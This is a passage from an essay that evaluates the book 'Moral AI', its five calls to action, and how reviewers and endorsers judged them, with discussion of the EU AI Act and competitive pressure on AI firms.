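The European Union's AI Act already covers much of what the American proposals leave out. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The Act's most detailed duties concern "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Makers of these systems must manage risks throughout the life cycle, design for human oversight and monitor the system after release. The monitoring duty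 addresses a problem that "Moral AI" criticizes, which is that teams neglect ethical faults once a product is on the market.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. Such a delay favours the companies that have prepared least.

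The Act allows some revision without a new law, because the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list within areas that the Act already names. It requires little civic participation. A public body must usually assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it, but the Act does not oblige the body to consult those people. The city with the fraud software could therefore meet this duty with an assessment that no benefit claimant had helped to write.

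## How reviewers judged the recommendations

Much of the published praise for *Moral AI* is for the book as a whole and doesn't cover whether anyone could carry out its five calls to action. Some of it comes from endorsers. Publishers usually ask well-known people in a field for endorsements before a book comes out, then print the favourable ones. An independent reviewer is freer to criticise the book.

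### Endorsements and short notices

Under the heading "Reviews", the American distributor's page for *Moral AI* prints five endorsements and one line from the journal *Nature*. Penguin Australia uses some of the same lines.

Abhishek Gupta, who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is the only one of the five endorsers to mention feasibility. He credits the authors with "feasible suggestions for balancing AI advancement with ethical considerations", but doesn't name one or explain what makes it feasible. He knew the subject, having summarised research on the gap between principles and practice in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). His summary noted that one collection of AI guidelines already held more than 100 documents. The researchers wanted companies to use impact assessments within a framework that was broad, flexible, participatory and possible to put into operation.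 The five calls are broad, and the fourth is about participation. It is harder to tell whether a company could put them into operation, and Gupta's endorsement does little to settle the question.

Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, thinks the book gives the best answer to whether people can build and use AI ethically, which she summarizes as "it is up to us, so we all have to make an effort". She agrees with the book's main argument but does not assess any of its calls to action. Her opinion of the first would have been valuable, since IBM has given away fairness tools for years.

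The other three endorsers are the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Railton and the medical ethicist Joseph Fins. They praise the book's practicality, judgement and balance without mentioning Chapter 7. The line from *Nature* calls the book a "stimulating analysis of moral dilemmas in AI" and lists the fields its examples come from.

Other reviewers had no part in selling the book. Ball (2024), in *A Faustian fable*, reviewed it for the *Times Literary Supplement* together with three other books on AI and robots. *Book review* (2026) runs five pages in the May issue of the *Journal of Human Values*. Books and Tribulations, a blog about fiction, published an ordinary reader's opinion in *Moral AI and How we het there* (2026). The blogger gave the book three stars, liked the material on the military, the Uber crash and kidney transplants, skimmed other parts and did not mention the calls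 to action.

### Szczęch's review

Damian Szczęch, a doctoral student in philosophy at the Catholic University of Lublin, criticises the book in much more detail. In their preface, the authors promise "actionable suggestions" for developing AI with less moral harm. Szczęch thinks they keep this promise only in Chapter 7, because the other chapters give no concrete guidance on developing AI. He adds that a call to action is not the same as a suggestion.

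He doesn't develop the distinction, but it is useful. A call to action is a statement that something ought to happen, such as "Train people in the ethics of AI". An actionable suggestion specifies what a particular person should do next, for example "Before the next project starts, have every product manager practise objecting to an unsafe launch". One way to test the five calls is to check whether each specifies who should act, a first step, a cost and a measure of success.

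Szczęch says the calls are addressed directly to AI makers. This fits the first four, although "AI makers" covers people with very different powers. An engineer, for example, can try out a bias test but cannot order a training programme. It does not fit the fifth, because only a government can make public policy, though Szczęch's Polish wording, literally "implement public rules", could be read as an instruction to a company.

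The third call comes closest to naming a first step. According to Ethics Unwrapped, the authors list the jobs in which people need training and want the courses to draw on behavioural ethics, so a company could begin by looking for a teacher in that field. Szczęch's wording of the other four leaves the starting point almost entirely open. Schaich Borg's separate essay for company leaders is more specific about the second call, telling them to start with an anonymous survey of employees.

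Neither reviewer reports a cost for any of the calls, though a manager with a deadline will ask about cost first. Suppose a company gives each of its 2,000 employees two days of training, and a day of an employee's time costs $600. The company would spend $2.4 million on employee time, plus the teachers' pay. Training only the 100 people in charge of products would take $120,000 of employee time and might bring most of the benefit.

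Success is hard to define because moral impact has no accepted measure. A company could still count simpler things, such as how many teams use a fairness tool or how many design decisions it changed after consulting the public. These counts would show only whether the company had followed a call to action.

By this test, the five recommendations are mostly just calls to action, as Szczęch says. But he fits all five into one sentence, while Chapter 7 is one of seven chapters in a 236-page book, so it is bound to contain details he leaves out. The result therefore applies more to his summary than to the chapter. It also doesn't prove Gupta wrong, because a vague recommendation can still be feasible. For example, almost any company could hold an ethics course next month, though it would have little idea which course to hold.

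In her 2022 paper on translational research, Schaich Borg was more specific than "Moral AI" about who should act. She assigned the work to AI researchers, partly because they had the expertise and the political leverage, and offered them "concrete steps" taken from other fields. She was writing for one profession, while a book for general readers has to address people who share no employer, budget or set of skills, so it loses some detail.

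#### Who the calls are for

Szczęch also complains that "Moral AI" never says who it is for. The early chapters explain the basics, which suggests an audience of beginners, but the calls to action are addressed to AI makers, who in his view certainly don't need the basics. Chapter 6 and parts of the Conclusion seem to be for researchers. He advises more advanced readers to concentrate on the last two chapters.

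He is right about some of the basics, since an engineer who trains models does not need a definition of AI. But the early chapters also explain ideas that an engineer may never have studied, including several definitions of privacy and the differences between distributive justice (who gets the benefits and burdens), retributive justice (whether a punishment fits the offence) and procedural justice (whether the process was fair). The medical AI developers who said they sometimes did not know what the ethical problems were might have found this useful. The third call also covers marketers and executives, and some of them could use the definition of AI.

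The mismatch is more serious for beginners. A reader who doesn't work in AI learns from the book's seven chapters what companies should do but has few ways to make them do it. Such a reader can take part in a consultation if invited and can support politicians who want regulation.

#### "Ethical" or "beneficial"

At the start of Chapter 7, the authors ask what people must do to ensure that AI's impact on their lives is "ethical". Szczęch marks the word with "[sic!]" and argues that the context calls for "beneficial". He points out that a technology can change daily life a great deal and still be morally neutral.

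Replacing "ethical" with "beneficial" would change the question, though. Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule its operations, and 950 of every 1,000 patients are treated a week sooner. The other 50, who are the sickest, wait a month longer because their operations are hard to schedule. The system is beneficial if measured by total waiting time, since it saves 950 weeks and adds a little over 200. Many people would still think it wrong to make the sickest patients wait longer for everyone else's convenience. The word "beneficial" could easily hide that objection, which "ethical" covers.

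Szczęch has a stronger point about the phrase "moral AI". He says the book does not distinguish between the tool, the way people use it and the process of making it. For example, he considers bias in a data set an error but morally neutral in itself, whereas he thinks training an AI on badly chosen data is open to moral judgement. Makers who do so knowingly or through negligence are to blame, while those who do so by accident must still correct it but may not be guilty of anything.

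The book's definition of moral AI partly answers this, because making deliberate decisions is a process. But the question at the start of Chapter 7 is about AI's impact, and a careful process can still have a bad result. The difference matters for the second call because one company might share its review procedure and another its figures on wrongly rejected applicants, and each could believe it had shared good practice in moral AI.

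#### Superficiality and the kidney project

Szczęch considers superficiality the book's greatest weakness. He finds that most topics are covered too briefly and are only loosely connected to moral AI. He says the authors often write as if AI were a conscious agent, even though they decline to decide whether it is one. He also objects that they never say which ethical theory they used to choose their basic values. But he finds the language clear, and he calls the kidney project in Chapter 6 innovative and the most important part of the book.

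Szczęch's doubts about that project affect the first call, since the project is the book's own example of a technical tool. Survey answers depend on how researchers word and order the questions, and what people decide after a lesson on transplants depends on how it was taught. He concludes that nobody could replicate the resulting model and that it would be tied to the culture that produced it. If he is right, a hospital in another country could not simply install it.

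"Impossible to replicate" is too strong, because another team could repeat the survey with several wordings and measure how much the answers change. The answers' dependence on culture is a more lasting problem, which suggests that hospitals should copy the method but collect their own answers. Szczęch also argues that giving the kidney to either patient A or patient B is infinitely better than doing nothing, and that neither choice is better than the other. Many people would reject the second claim if A could expect twenty more years of life and B only one.

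### The objection from competition

The Ethics Unwrapped review is much more favourable to Chapter 7. The reviewers call it "a very useful contribution" and "heartily agree" that training should use behavioural ethics. Ethics Unwrapped teaches that subject, and the site links to its own introductory video, so the reviewers know the field but also have a stake in the recommendation. They do not assess whether companies would adopt any of the five calls.

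The review contains the material for a serious objection, which is that the calls may not withstand a race between companies and between states that the authors expect to continue. The passages it cites on this race are on pages 45, 161 and 234. Chapter 7, which contains the calls, starts on page 189, and Szczęch gives the length of the book's longest part as 41 pages, so all three passages fall outside that chapter. The authors do discuss commercial pressure in Chapter 7, as one reason product teams neglect ethics.

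An earlier post on the same site, Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical AI Moral Judgments Swamped by Competitive Forces*, sets out the argument in full. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. Less than two years later, companies were racing to release such models. According to the post, Microsoft had six principles for responsible AI and broke most of them when competition increased. Researchers fear that a rival will publish first. American states attract technology companies by removing regulations, and national politicians hesitate to hold back their own firms while China catches up.

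An example shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two companies are about to launch rival products, and each must decide whether to spend two months on an ethical review. If both do, each earns $50 million. If only one does, it earns $20 million and its faster rival earns $70 million. If neither does, each earns $40 million, because faults in the products drive some customers away. Each company earns more by skipping the review, whatever its rival does. So both skip it and earn less than if both had done it.

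The first two calls could help by making the review faster. With good tools and a tested procedure, it might take three days, and a company that skipped it may gain very little from a three-day head start. Discussion with users would matter if customers then refused to buy from a company that ignored them.

Training changes these incentives least. The Ethics Unwrapped post describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who thought there was a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. Asked how they could keep building it, the employee said that in the meantime "I get to have a nice house and car". This employee saw the problem without taking a course. A course might help colleagues notice when self-interest is distorting their judgement, but their salaries would still depend on the launch.

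Public policy can change the incentives directly. If a government fines any company $25 million for skipping the review, a company that skips it earns $45 million when its rival does the review and $15 million when its rival doesn't. Doing the review would earn it $50 million in the first case and $20 million in the second, so both companies do it.

The fine works less well if one company is abroad, beyond the government's reach. That company skips the review and earns $70 million, while the domestic one obeys the law and earns $20 million. Politicians fear this result when they hesitate to regulate. A government can avoid part of the problem by applying its rules to everything sold in its market, wherever the maker is based, as the European Union does with the AI Act. This protects domestic firms from careless foreign competitors in the home market. It has little effect on a race for military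 advantage, because the winner may not need to sell anything.

Rivalry with China does not rule out every safety measure. The post notes that the Biden administration issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI even though it also wanted to win the race and limited China's access to American computer chips. But the order only encouraged developers to act, and President Trump rescinded it soon after he took office.

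The Ethics Unwrapped post says its facts are insufficient to decide whether AI should slow down. It ends by endorsing the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's advice that America should prepare for AI's impact. The five calls are easier to defend as preparation than as a way to stop an AI race. They also cover many systems that have little to do with such a race. A firm that sells hiring software has competitors and deadlines, but it can test its product for bias without giving China an advantage.
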